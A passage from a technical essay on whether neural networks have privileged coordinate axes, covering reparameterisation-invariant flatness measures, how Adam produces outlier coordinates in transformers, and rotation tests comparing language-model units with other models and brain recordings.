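Transformers need more than this because the weights inside their attention heads can change in additional ways without changing the network's behaviour. In *Hide & Seek*, Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) attributed the weak correlation that others had found between flatness and performance in transformers to this freedom. They treated each group of equivalent weight settings as a single point and measured flatness in the space of those points. Their measure correlated strongly with performance on text and image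 classification. A rough approximation to it reproduced older measures, such as the one that multiplies by weight sizes, but they needed a more accurate approximation to recover the correlation.

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, use the Fisher matrix F, which measures how much the model's predictions change when the weights do. They define sharpness as the trace of F⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian, and prove that it does not change under smooth reparameterisation. But the proof requires F to be invertible. If we can move the weights continuously without changing any prediction, F is zero in that direction and therefore not invertible. Dinh and colleagues exploited this situation, so the proof does not answer their objection for ordinary ReLU networks. In practice, Ahmed and colleagues add a small constant to a simplified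 version of F, and they acknowledge that the result is only approximately invariant.

### Counting effective parameters

A more robust approach is to ask how quickly the region of low loss shrinks as we lower the tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of it. For small ε, up to a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call the exponent λ the local learning coefficient. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters. In the toy network, the width of the strip around ab = 1 is proportional to ε^(1/2), so its area within any small region around a minimum is too, and λ = 1/2. The network has two weights but only one effective parameter, because only the product ab affects its output.

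Reparameterisation can change c but not the exponent λ, because a smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse multiplies small volumes near the minimum by a factor that stays between two positive constants. Moving from a = b = 1 to a = 10 and b = 0.1 therefore leaves λ at 1/2, while the curvature rises from 4 to about 200. Such a change of variables also preserves the dimension of a family of curves.

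We can see the effect of attention's freedom by counting. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, studied a graph-attention model in which only the query and key matrices can vary. These contain 2dk weights, but the choice of G uses up k² of them, and under their assumptions

λ = (2dk − k²)/2

when the product of the two matrices has its full rank, k. With d = 768 and k = 64, there are 98,304 weights and 94,208 effective parameters. A product of lower rank leaves further freedom that this formula does not cover.

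For a whole network, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling nearby weights. For a ReLU network with 1,863,690 weights, trained to classify handwritten digits, Lau and colleagues got estimates around 1,000, the value for an ordinary model with about 2,000 parameters. They also rescaled two layers of a small network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same. But to make this practical they adjusted the sampler by hand to match each rescaling, so the test does not show that an off-the-shelf estimator is invariant. Researchers have since applied the method to models with up to 9 billion parameters, according to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026).

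The local learning coefficient still depends on how the model represents its functions. Lau and colleagues give the example

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), with w between 0 and 1

where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 1, which gives f₁, λ is 1/2. Near w = 0, which gives f₂, the loss grows only as w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16 and the lookup table counts as simpler. If we use v = w⁸ as the parameter instead, the model contains the same functions, but λ is 1/2 for both. This does not contradict the invariance proof, because w = v^(1/8) is not smooth at zero. Lau and colleagues accept that λ measures how complex a function is for a particular model to implement, and is not a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. They suspect that for neural networks it might depend less on the model than this contrived example suggests.

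### Choosing angles on principle

Interpretability researchers often treat two features as unrelated if their directions are at right angles. A rotation preserves angles, but merging the gains into the unembedding can change the angles between the vectors u_t without affecting any prediction. More generally, the predictions depend only on dot products between unembedding vectors and final vectors, so we could multiply every unembedding vector by any invertible matrix B and every final vector by (B⁻¹)ᵀ without changing the predictions.

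Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a way to choose the angles in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as a word's language and its grammatical gender can. They then look for an inner product, the operation that defines lengths and angles, that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. They also assume that such concepts are statistically independent across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. With a conventional choice of scale, this leads to what they call the causal inner product:

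⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary.

Suppose Σ is the identity matrix and two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If B maps (x, y) to (x + y, y), the directions become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart by the usual measure. But Σ becomes BBᵀ, so the causal inner product of the new directions is still zero. Every invertible B leaves the causal inner product unchanged, since (Bu)ᵀ(BΣBᵀ)⁻¹(Bv) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

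The causal inner product can be justified without reference to the stored coordinates, but it depends on the vocabulary, in which a rare word fragment counts as much as "the", and on the decision that separable concepts should be perpendicular. It also gives us no reason to prefer one set of axes, because in coordinates where Σ is the identity, we can rotate the axes without changing any causal inner product.

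### One rank, many decompositions

If a measure gives different values for two equivalent versions of a network, it partly describes the coordinates, and an analyst who reports a low value has to explain why they used those coordinates. Passing the test removes this objection, but it does not tell us what the parts are. Suppose the value–output product of a head acts on two dimensions as the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its rank is 2 in every basis, so the smallest number of rank-one pieces that add up to it is also 2. One way to write it as two such pieces is

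3·(1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ + 1·(0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ

and another is

(1, 1)(1.5, 0.5)ᵀ + (1, −1)(1.5, −0.5)ᵀ

Both decompositions use two pieces and give the same matrix, as do infinitely many others. If we also require the pieces to be perpendicular in both their input and output directions, only the first remains. But if the two diagonal entries were equal, infinitely many would still remain. The local learning coefficient doesn't determine which decomposition to use, because it assigns a number to a set of weights without dividing them into parts.

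Changes of coordinates that preserve the network's function can only reorder and rescale ReLU neurons, except in degenerate cases and where deeper networks have hidden symmetries. Analysts who start from different but equivalent weights will therefore agree on which neurons are active for a given input. The architecture does not single out any axes in the residual stream, so any special axes there must come from training or the data.

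## Where special axes in a network come from

Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large language models take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues asked why these extreme values line up with the coordinate axes, which have no special role in the architecture. If a model represented its features in arbitrary directions, each feature would spread over all d coordinates and contribute about 1/√d of its size to each. For d = 1,280 this is less than 3 per cent, so even a large feature should not produce a few huge coordinates.

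### Measuring outliers with kurtosis

Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 200 million parameters. They ran it on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens and called any value above 6 in absolute size an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the residual stream's 1,280 coordinates had outliers.

They also wanted a measure that did not depend on a chosen threshold, and settled on kurtosis. For a vector with coordinates x₁, …, x_d and mean μ,

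kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [average of (xᵢ − μ)²]²

The fourth power gives extreme values a large weight. The kurtosis is about 1,278 if only one of 1,280 coordinates is nonzero, and 1 if half are 1 and half are −1.

Without a privileged basis, the kurtosis of an activation vector's coordinates should be about 3. Each feature would then have a random direction, which we can generate by drawing every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and rescaling. An activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions, and weighted sums of independent Gaussian variables are also Gaussian. The vector's coordinates should therefore look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3.

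The model's activations had a kurtosis much higher than 3. Randomly rotating the same activations reduced the kurtosis to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values depended on the native axes.

A kurtosis well above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out. Features could lie exactly on the axes and still give a kurtosis of 3 if their values were Gaussian. Elhage and colleagues thought this unlikely because they expected many features to be sparse.

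### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

LayerNorm was an obvious candidate for the source of the special axes, because subtracting the mean and applying a separate gain to each coordinate both depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain and acts the same way in every rotated basis. The new model performed as well as the old one, but its activations were at least as heavy-tailed.

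Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that rounding might be the cause of the special axes. When a computer adds a small number to a much larger one, it loses some of the small number's digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Rotating the trained model hardly affected its loss, so the finished model did not rely on this separation. To test whether rounding mattered during training, the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in.

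In the shared-rotation model, every layer reads Rh instead of the stream vector h, where R is a single random rotation, and the model multiplies every layer's output by R⁻¹ before adding it to the stream. If we write h′ = Rh, each layer reads h′ and adds its usual output to it. If the normalisation doesn't depend on the axes, this is the baseline model with its stream stored in different coordinates, so it should train equally well unless rounding in the stream matters.

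In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write has its own random rotation, so no single change of coordinates turns the model back into the baseline. But each rotation R multiplies a trainable weight matrix, such as W₁. The product W₁R can equal any matrix that W₁ can, so the rotations do not limit which functions the model can compute.

Both models trained essentially as well as the baseline, and in both the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. Their tails differed in the coordinates that the layers compute in. In the shared-rotation model, h′ had tails about as heavy as the baseline's. In the independent-rotations model, the inputs to the MLPs had only slight tails, mainly in the early layers. The outliers therefore seem to depend on many layers working in the same axes, whatever coordinates the stream is in. This is strong evidence against the rounding explanation.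 It also means that a transformer can learn just as well without special axes shared by all its layers.

After ruling out these explanations, Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the model's weights during training. They called this conclusion provisional because they had not trained a model without Adam.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

Training computes a gradient g, which lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small step in the opposite direction:

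w → w − ηg

where w is the vector of weights and η sets the size of the step. Suppose that rotating the weights by a matrix Q does not change the loss. The gradient at the rotated weights is Qg, and the step is −ηQg, which is the original step rotated by Q. A training run that starts from rotated weights is therefore a rotated copy of the original run. If the random starting weights favour no axes, SGD gives no axes an advantage either.

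Adam uses

w → w − ηm / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant. Adam computes m and v separately for each weight, so a weight with small but steady gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces the dependence on the basis to the squaring, because squaring coordinates and then rotating them gives a different result from rotating them first.

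Suppose there are two weights and the steepest way downhill is along (3, 1). SGD moves in that direction in every basis. Adam's first step moves each coordinate downhill by the same amount, so it goes along (1, 1). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the downhill direction becomes (2.83, −1.41), and Adam moves along (1, −1) in the new coordinates. This is the direction (1, 0) in the original coordinates, so Adam takes a different path down the same slope.

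Singh tested this inside attention heads, where rotating the queries and keys together leaves the scores unchanged. Singh trained two copies of a small transformer on addition modulo 47, using the same data in the same order. One copy started with its queries and keys rotated, so both computed the same function at first. With SGD, they continued to agree up to rounding error. With Adam, their outputs differed after one step, by about 10,000 times as much as when Singh instead perturbed the weights by 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, their query–key products differed by 56 per cent. The copies did not diverge under a version of Adam that uses one scale for all the weights, so the divergence comes from Adam's separate scale for each weight.

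*How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) describes the same dependence and proposes a change of parameters that removes it.

### Training the same model with Adam and with SGD

The theory predicts that outliers will disappear if we replace Adam with SGD. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, the kurtosis rose above 100 under Adam but stayed at about 3 under SGD with momentum. Momentum adds a running average of past gradients, and the update still commutes with rotation. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

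In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with a 130-million-parameter model. They also designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rescaling, and rotates the resulting step back. OrthoAdam still favours certain axes in weight space, but they are random and unrelated to the native ones.

Some of their models also used a modified softmax. Softmax turns attention scores into weights that add up to one, and the modified version lets a head give every token a weight close to zero. Perplexity, in the last column, measures the error in predicting the next token, so lower is better.

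| Optimiser | Normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one gain | modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (similar to Adam, without m) | one gain | modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | one gain | modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | one gain | modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | one gain | modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | one gain | ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |
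| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, a gain per coordinate | modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | modified | 188.4 | 26.6 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others, so OrthoAdam is the fairer comparison. Models trained with it reached nearly the same perplexity as models trained with Adam in the same number of steps, without the outliers.

However, the last three rows show that Adam is not the only source of outliers. Elhage and colleagues removed LayerNorm but kept Adam, which could still produce outliers. Kaul and colleagues removed Adam's bias toward the native axes, and the outliers came back when they gave each coordinate its own gain. We can merge these gains into the next weight matrices after training, but during training each gain scales one native coordinate, so the axes are not interchangeable.

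The ordinary softmax mainly affects the first token. A head's attention weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant, and the head often gives most of the weight to the first token. In models of the same size that Kaul and colleagues trained for longer, switching to OrthoAdam while keeping the ordinary softmax lowered the average kurtosis on later tokens from about 142 to 20, but on the first token only from 515 to 446.

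Other ways of reducing the role of separate scales also reduce the outliers. A larger ε makes differences in v matter less, and *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that increasing ε lowered the kurtosis of one kind of transformer from 29 to 16. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) prevent outliers by combining the Muon optimiser, a single-gain RMSNorm and a learned projection of the embeddings. Singh proves that Muon commutes with rotation.

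An axis can be special without having extreme values. De Varda and colleagues found that the stream's native axes have almost no advantage over rotated ones before training but gain one during training. They suggest that Adam may be responsible, or that a coordinate may become special because a few MLP neurons supply most of its input, but they tested neither explanation.

### Activation functions that favour other directions

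The nonlinear function in an MLP makes the neuron axes matter to the computation, but activations could still spread evenly in all directions. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested whether activations gather around the function's privileged directions.

Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct it. Their activation functions applied tanh along chosen directions instead of the native axes. One network had 24 units and 48 chosen directions. To avoid favouring the native axes in other ways, Bird used gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam and left out normalisation. Bird swept a narrow cone through activation space and counted the activations inside it. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions or as far from them as possible, and showed no preference for the native axes.

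In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird removed the preferred directions altogether. The experiment compares two functions:

- ordinary tanh: f(x) = (tanh x₁, …, tanh x_n)
- isotropic tanh: f(x) = tanh(|x|) · x/|x|

where |x| is the length of x. The isotropic version shortens a vector without changing its direction, so it commutes with every rotation. On the native axes the two functions agree. Both map (1.41, 0) to about (0.89, 0). But ordinary tanh maps (1, 1), which has the same length, to (0.76, 0.76), a vector of length 1.08, while isotropic tanh maps it to (0.63, 0.63), which still has length 0.89.

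When autoencoders trained on photographs used ordinary tanh, their activations gathered into narrow beams, mostly along the axes or the diagonals between them. With isotropic tanh, the activations usually spread out smoothly, though some deeper networks also formed clusters, generally not along the axes. Leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, gave similar results. In all these experiments, Bird examined a layer that came before any activation function, so the beams could not simply be the shape of the function's output. Training must have changed the earlier weights to suit the function that came later.

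The networks were small, and Bird judged the beams mainly by looking at density plots. Within those limits, the comparison is good evidence that the activation function caused the beams, because nothing else differed. Bird also found preliminary signs that networks with beams reconstructed images less accurately, so the beams may not help with the task.

An activation function can also keep the axes of different layers aligned. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, trained 16-layer networks in which each layer adds the output of its activation function directly to a shared stream. They took the input direction to which each layer responds most strongly and measured how closely it aligned between neighbouring layers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Alignment was 0.96 with ReLU, 0.26 without an activation function, and 0.44 with a nonlinear function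 that commutes with rotation.

In a network without activation functions, a change of coordinates can rotate one layer relative to the next without changing the network's output. In a run that started from very small weights, the axes of neighbouring layers agreed almost perfectly after one pass through the data, but agreement had fallen to about 0.19 by the fifteenth pass. The gradient has no component along the directions that preserve the output, but Adam's rescaling adds one. Removing that component from every update kept agreement between 0.83 and 0.93 over the period when it had previously collapsed. Adam had therefore been turning the layers' axes away from each other in this network, although it helps create special axes in a transformer's residual stream.

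Jeong and colleagues also applied a nonlinear function to the value vectors in a transformer's attention heads. The axes of these vectors are normally arbitrary. With the function added, alignment between the main directions of the values in neighbouring layers rose from 0.04 to 0.47, while perplexity changed by less than it varied between training runs. A designer can therefore give a network special axes without measurably changing how well it predicts text.

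### Objectives that order the coordinates

A training objective can also distinguish the axes by giving each coordinate a different role. For example, an autoencoder might compute ABx, where B turns the input x into a code of d numbers and A turns the code back into an estimate of x. As with a head's value and output matrices, we can rotate the code and undo the rotation in A without changing the estimate, so an objective that depends only on the estimate does not determine the code's axes.

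Matryoshka learning, named after nested Russian dolls, also trains the first part of the code to work without the rest. Talukder and colleagues study a version that includes every possible length:

loss = |x − x̂⁽¹⁾|² + |x − x̂⁽²⁾|² + … + |x − x̂⁽ᵈ⁾|²

where x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ is the estimate from the first m coordinates alone.

Suppose the data vary independently in two perpendicular directions, with variance 9 in one and 1 in the other, and the code also has two perpendicular axes. Both coordinates together reproduce the data perfectly at any rotation. But if the first axis makes an angle θ with the direction of larger variance, the first coordinate alone leaves an average squared error of

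9 sin²θ + cos²θ

This is 1 at 0 degrees, 5 at 45 degrees and 9 at 90 degrees. The loss is therefore lowest when the first axis lies along the direction of larger variance and the second is at right angles to it, which leaves only their signs undetermined. If both variances were equal, every angle would give the same loss.

Talukder and colleagues prove the general result for linear autoencoders with perpendicular axes of unit length. As long as the variances differ, the axes are the principal components of the data, in order of decreasing variance. If the objective uses only the first 2, first 4 and first 8 coordinates, the axes can still rotate within each block (coordinates 1–2, 3–4 and 5–8). Training the network to separate labelled classes instead of reconstructing the data produces different axes, ordered by how well they separate the classes. The researchers recovered these axes almost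 perfectly on synthetic data but less well on real images, and they attribute the difference to difficulties in training.

They also trained nonlinear classifiers on handwritten digits and checked whether the coordinates with the largest average values were the most useful on their own. The rank correlation was 0.956 for Matryoshka learning and 0.850 for a rival method that penalises the absolute size of each coordinate, more heavily for later ones. Such a penalty can also order the coordinates, but the order reflects the task less closely.

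An autoencoder's Matryoshka axes matter when we sometimes keep only the first few coordinates to save space, because rotating the axes then changes the result. If we always decode the whole code, we can rotate the axes and compensate in A.

### Axes that the function does not need

The outlier coordinates are a real property of a trained transformer, and analysts examining the same weights will find the same ones. But Elhage and colleagues could rotate them away without changing what the model computed, and models trained with OrthoAdam predicted text about as well without them. A short list of extreme coordinates is therefore poor evidence that those coordinates are parts of the computation. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outliers represent no meaningful feature of the text, because the same coordinates are extreme whatever the input.

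The axes can still matter when somebody processes the stored numbers one by one. Engineers often round a model's weights to four bits each to save memory, and rounding depends on the basis even where the original computation does not. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, Kaul and colleagues found that simple rounding raised the perplexity from 13.4 to about 3,578 after ordinary training with Adam, but only from 13.3 to 13.6 after training with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax.

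The optimiser can also affect measures of simplicity that don't depend on the basis. Singh measured the effective rank of the change that training made to each head's query–key product, which is roughly the number of directions in which the change is substantial. The average was 12.3 with SGD, 14.2 with the version of Adam that shares one scale, and 17.1 with ordinary Adam. Rotating the trained heads can't remove this difference, so decomposing the changes into as few rank-one pieces as possible may require more pieces for a network trained with Adam.

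## How far a network's own axes differ from random ones

Only a few of the residual stream's coordinates take extreme values. The others might still be special in a less visible way, for example if each responds to much the same sentences as some coordinate of another model. We can test this by matching individual axes to a target, then rotating the axes and seeing whether the match gets worse.

### The rotation test

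Suppose a layer has two units whose responses to four sentences, (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), are uncorrelated. The target is a unit in another network with the same responses as the first unit, so in the native basis the best match has a correlation of 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each new coordinate mixes the two units equally, and the best match falls to 0.71. The rotation preserves the distances between the activations for the four sentences, so a measure that uses only distances would give the same result in both bases. If the target were instead an equal mix of the two units, the best match would be 0.71 in the native basis and 1 in the rotated one.

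A real comparison involves hundreds of axes. For each target unit, the analyst picks the axis with the strongest correlation, positive or negative, and then averages the correlations over all target units. With so many axes, some will match well by chance, so the analyst picks the axis on one set of sentences and measures the correlation on another. If randomly rotated axes score as well as the native ones, the native axes are arbitrary with respect to this target.

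Early comparisons on image classifiers gave conflicting results. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activated a random combination of units were as easy to interpret as those that most strongly activated a single unit. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues checked units against labelled concepts, such as objects and textures, and found fewer matches after rotating the axes. The difference in method may explain the disagreement, since people can find a theme in almost any handful of similar images, whereas Bau's team tested every basis against the same fixed list of labels.

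### Twelve language models and three kinds of target

In November 2026 de Varda and colleagues applied the rotation test to the residual streams of 12 language models from six families. The models have between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Three are Mamba models, which do not use the transformer architecture.

The researchers first compared one language model, Pythia-160M, with eleven others and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed, giving every model the same 627 sentences. The average score was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 with randomly rotated ones, a difference of 0.021. In every pair, rotating the axes further lowered the score. The second Pythia had the highest native score, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as in the other pairs. The advantage of the native axes therefore doesn't depend on the two models sharing an architecture.

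The second target was the human brain. In two earlier experiments, people had read the same sentences in a scanner that records activity in small cubes of tissue, called voxels. Rotating a model's axes lowered its average score from 0.065 to 0.054 in the first experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the second, drops of 17 and 27 per cent. All the scores are low, partly because the recordings are noisy. Even among the most reliable fifth of the voxels, responses to the same sentences in two different sessions correlated on average at only 0.089 in the first experiment and 0.131 in the second.

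The third target was a set of linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant people find a word.

| Target | Native score minus rotated score | Native axes ahead in |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
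| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Correct categories ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

A few enormous activations don't explain these results, because the researchers left out the first token of each sentence, whose activations were orders of magnitude larger than the rest in most models and inflated the effect. They also repeated the test at four depths for each of the eight targets. The native axes did better in all 32 cases, and significantly so in 28. The result is weakest for the smaller brain experiment, where the advantage becomes marginal if only positive correlations count as matches.

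### A small difference in every pair

A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in a target unit, and one of 0.25 accounts for about 6 per cent, so the native axes are hardly more useful than random ones for predicting another model's units.

However, the native axes were ahead in all 12 pairs. If native and rotated axes were equally good, so that each pair was like a fair coin toss, the probability of all 12 coming out the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹², or about 0.0005. De Varda and colleagues report this p-value, which is the lowest their test can give for 12 pairs. It would be the same if every difference were ten times smaller, so it is evidence that the advantage is consistent, not that it is large. The pairs are also not independent, because they all include Pythia-160M and several of the other models are different sizes of the same model. If we counted only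 the six families as separate cases, the probability would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03.

An average difference of 0.021 could arise if every unit matched slightly better in the native basis. It could also arise if 3 per cent of the units had near-perfect partners with a correlation of 0.95 while the rest gained nothing, since 0.03 × (0.95 − 0.25) = 0.021. In the second case, an analyst could treat the small group as parts that different models share and ignore the other axes.

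De Varda and colleagues found that some information is concentrated in a few units. For each linguistic feature, they fitted a weighted sum of a model's units to predict the feature, then used kurtosis to measure how concentrated the weights were. In every model, the weights were concentrated on fewer units in the native basis than after random rotations. These weights came from the researchers' fit, not from the model, so the result shows that someone can read the features from a few units but leaves open whether the model's later layers do so.

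The matching rule also lets several target units share one axis. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) shows that such a rule makes a layer with many units look similar to almost anything. If network Z contains copies of all the units in X and Y, then X and Y can each score 1 against Z while scoring 0 against each other. This is a reason not to read much into a score of 0.27 by itself, but it matters less for the difference between 0.27 and 0.25, because a rotated layer has as many axes as the original.

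### The advantage grows during training

To see when the advantage appears, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in random seed and the order of training data. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 29 stages of training. The native axes' average advantage was 0.003 before training, which is not distinguishable from zero, and 0.014 after 143,000 steps. Most of the increase came after step 30,000, and the advantage was still growing when training ended.

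In the four larger sizes, the native and rotated scores both peaked within about the first 2,000 steps and then fell, while the gap between them slowly widened. So the gap did not grow simply because the models became more alike. The cause is unknown, though Adam is one possible cause, as it is for the outlier coordinates.

### The best possible rotation

Random rotations provide a baseline for the native axes. To estimate the highest possible score, de Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation that gives the best match. This rotation beat the native axes for every model and every target. For the linguistic features, the best rotations reached average correlations between 0.58 and 0.78, far above the native scores. A single rotation fitted to all the features did almost as well as separate rotations for each task.

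To match a feature, the search only has to point one axis along the direction that best predicts it. The tests involve 23 features, counting each kind of rating and each grammatical contrast separately, and even the smallest of these models has hundreds of dimensions, which is plenty for 23 nearly perpendicular directions. The search therefore gives meanings to at most 23 axes, and the features don't constrain how the remaining hundreds are arranged. So the result doesn't show that each model has a hidden basis in which every axis has a meaning.

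For the brain data, the native axes come closer to the best rotation. Across all the voxels that respond to language, the scores in the larger experiment were 0.037 for random rotations, 0.044 for the native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. In the smaller one, they were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both experiments, the native axes score about a third of the way from random rotations to the best one.

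### Vision and hearing

De Varda and colleagues took their test from research on the senses. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) compared brain recordings with networks trained on natural images and sounds. They found that axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between networks and the brain systems for the same sense. In the best-known case, which is older, many cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to edges at a particular angle, and Yamins and Nayebi point out that similar units appear in the early layers of image networks that nobody trained to detect edges.

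Other cells respond selectively to faces, places or food, perhaps because these things matter to human survival. But *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* notes that artificial networks also develop units that respond to one class of image, even though the classes have no biological importance for them. This selectivity must therefore have at least one source besides biology.

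Khosla and colleagues also report that these axes have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to the neurons that receive their output. Having fewer active neurons saves a brain energy, but it may not save an ordinary computer any work, because multiplying by zero usually takes as much computation as multiplying by any other number.

According to de Varda and colleagues, the native axes of sensory brain areas and image networks are much closer to the best rotation than those of language models. They suggest that language may need more mixing because the same activations have to carry grammar, word meaning and reasoning. But activation functions typically act directly on the units of an image network and not on those of a residual stream, so the difference could also come from where in the network the axes were tested. Running the test on the MLP neurons of language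 models would help separate the two explanations.

### What "partially canonical" allows

De Varda and colleagues call the native axes of language models partially canonical, meaning that they are neither arbitrary nor the uniquely right ones. Studying single coordinates can therefore reveal something that studying random directions would miss, and comparing two models only by distances leaves out part of what they share. A coordinate can be special in this sense even if it responds to several unrelated things, because the test requires only that it match a target better than a random direction does.

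But the result gives little support for counting active coordinates of the residual stream as components. Rotating Pythia's stream without changing the function the model computes would lower its matching score to the level of the rotated axes. The shared axes therefore reflect where training tends to store information, not the model's function.

### The direction of the predicted token

A direction that is not an axis can also stand out because of what the network does with it. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes the prediction direction, the unembedding vector of the model's current top-ranked token. This direction changes from token to token, so it does not belong to a fixed basis. When we rotate the residual stream and the unembedding together, the prediction direction rotates with them.

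Guda studied 18 models with between 7 billion and 120 billion parameters, and split each residual stream vector into four perpendicular parts:

h = h_P + h_D + h_S + h_F

The first part, P, lies along the prediction direction. Guda then removes P and finds the few directions in which the remainders vary most from prompt to prompt. The part along these directions is D, the part along the next few is S, and the rest is F. All three are perpendicular to the prediction direction, so when Guda describes D as closer to the prediction than S, and S as closer than F, this refers only to the order in which the method finds them.

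To see what each part does, Guda scrambled it by applying a fixed random rotation within it at every step as the model wrote. This changes the direction of the activations but not their size. Guda reports in a post that scrambling D changed the first token for 64 per cent of prompts. It also changed the kind of response in 42 per cent of cases, for example from continuing a story to commenting on it. Scrambling S usually left the first few tokens intact and changed the kind of response in only 9 per cent of cases. When Guda scrambled 12 random directions instead, the text stayed the same for about 23 tokens on average.

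These effects are large, but it is unclear how much they depend on the prediction direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is typically about 89 degrees from any single axis and about 87 degrees from the space that 12 axes span. We should therefore expect almost any direction to be close to 90 degrees from the main axes of variation, so the prediction direction's angle of 84 to 87 degrees is less striking than Guda suggests. Because the prediction direction is nearly perpendicular to these axes, removing it may hardly change which directions vary most, and D could be much the same as the directions an analyst would find without removing it. Scrambling the directions of greatest variation may do more damage than scrambling random ones whatever the analyst removes first. A better test of the anchor would repeat the procedure with another token's unembedding vector in place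 of the predicted token's.

The preprint also claims that the region near the prediction stays narrow however wide the model is. For a set of 224 short questions, D had about four effective dimensions in models whose streams have between 2,880 and 8,192 coordinates. But every model answered the same questions, and the region's width depends on how varied the questions are. In later experiments, Guda found that rewording the questions barely changed the width, while adding more distinct questions increased it substantially. The constant width may therefore be due as much to the prompts as to the models.

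### Directions for words a model might say later

Researchers at Anthropic use "privileged" for a larger set of directions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which they published in July 2026, introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream there would change the final vector, at the same token and at later ones. They average the result over positions in a thousand texts to get a matrix J_ℓ. The lens vector for a token with unembedding vector u is then

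uᵀJ_ℓ

and it points in the direction that, on average, most increases the model's tendency to produce that token now or later.

Suppose a stream has two dimensions and the later layers, on average, turn vectors by 90 degrees, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). A token with the unembedding vector (0, 1) then has the lens vector (1, 0). Guda's method would use (0, 1) at every layer, which makes layers easy to compare but ignores the turn.

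When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done" that appeared in neither the request nor the answer. When they suppressed the part of the activations that consists of a few strong lens vectors, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at more complex reasoning. They also found that lens vectors interact with more of the model's weights, in both earlier and later layers, than other directions that represent something in the model. They call the lens vectors mechanistically privileged for this reason.

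### What a direction must do to deserve the word

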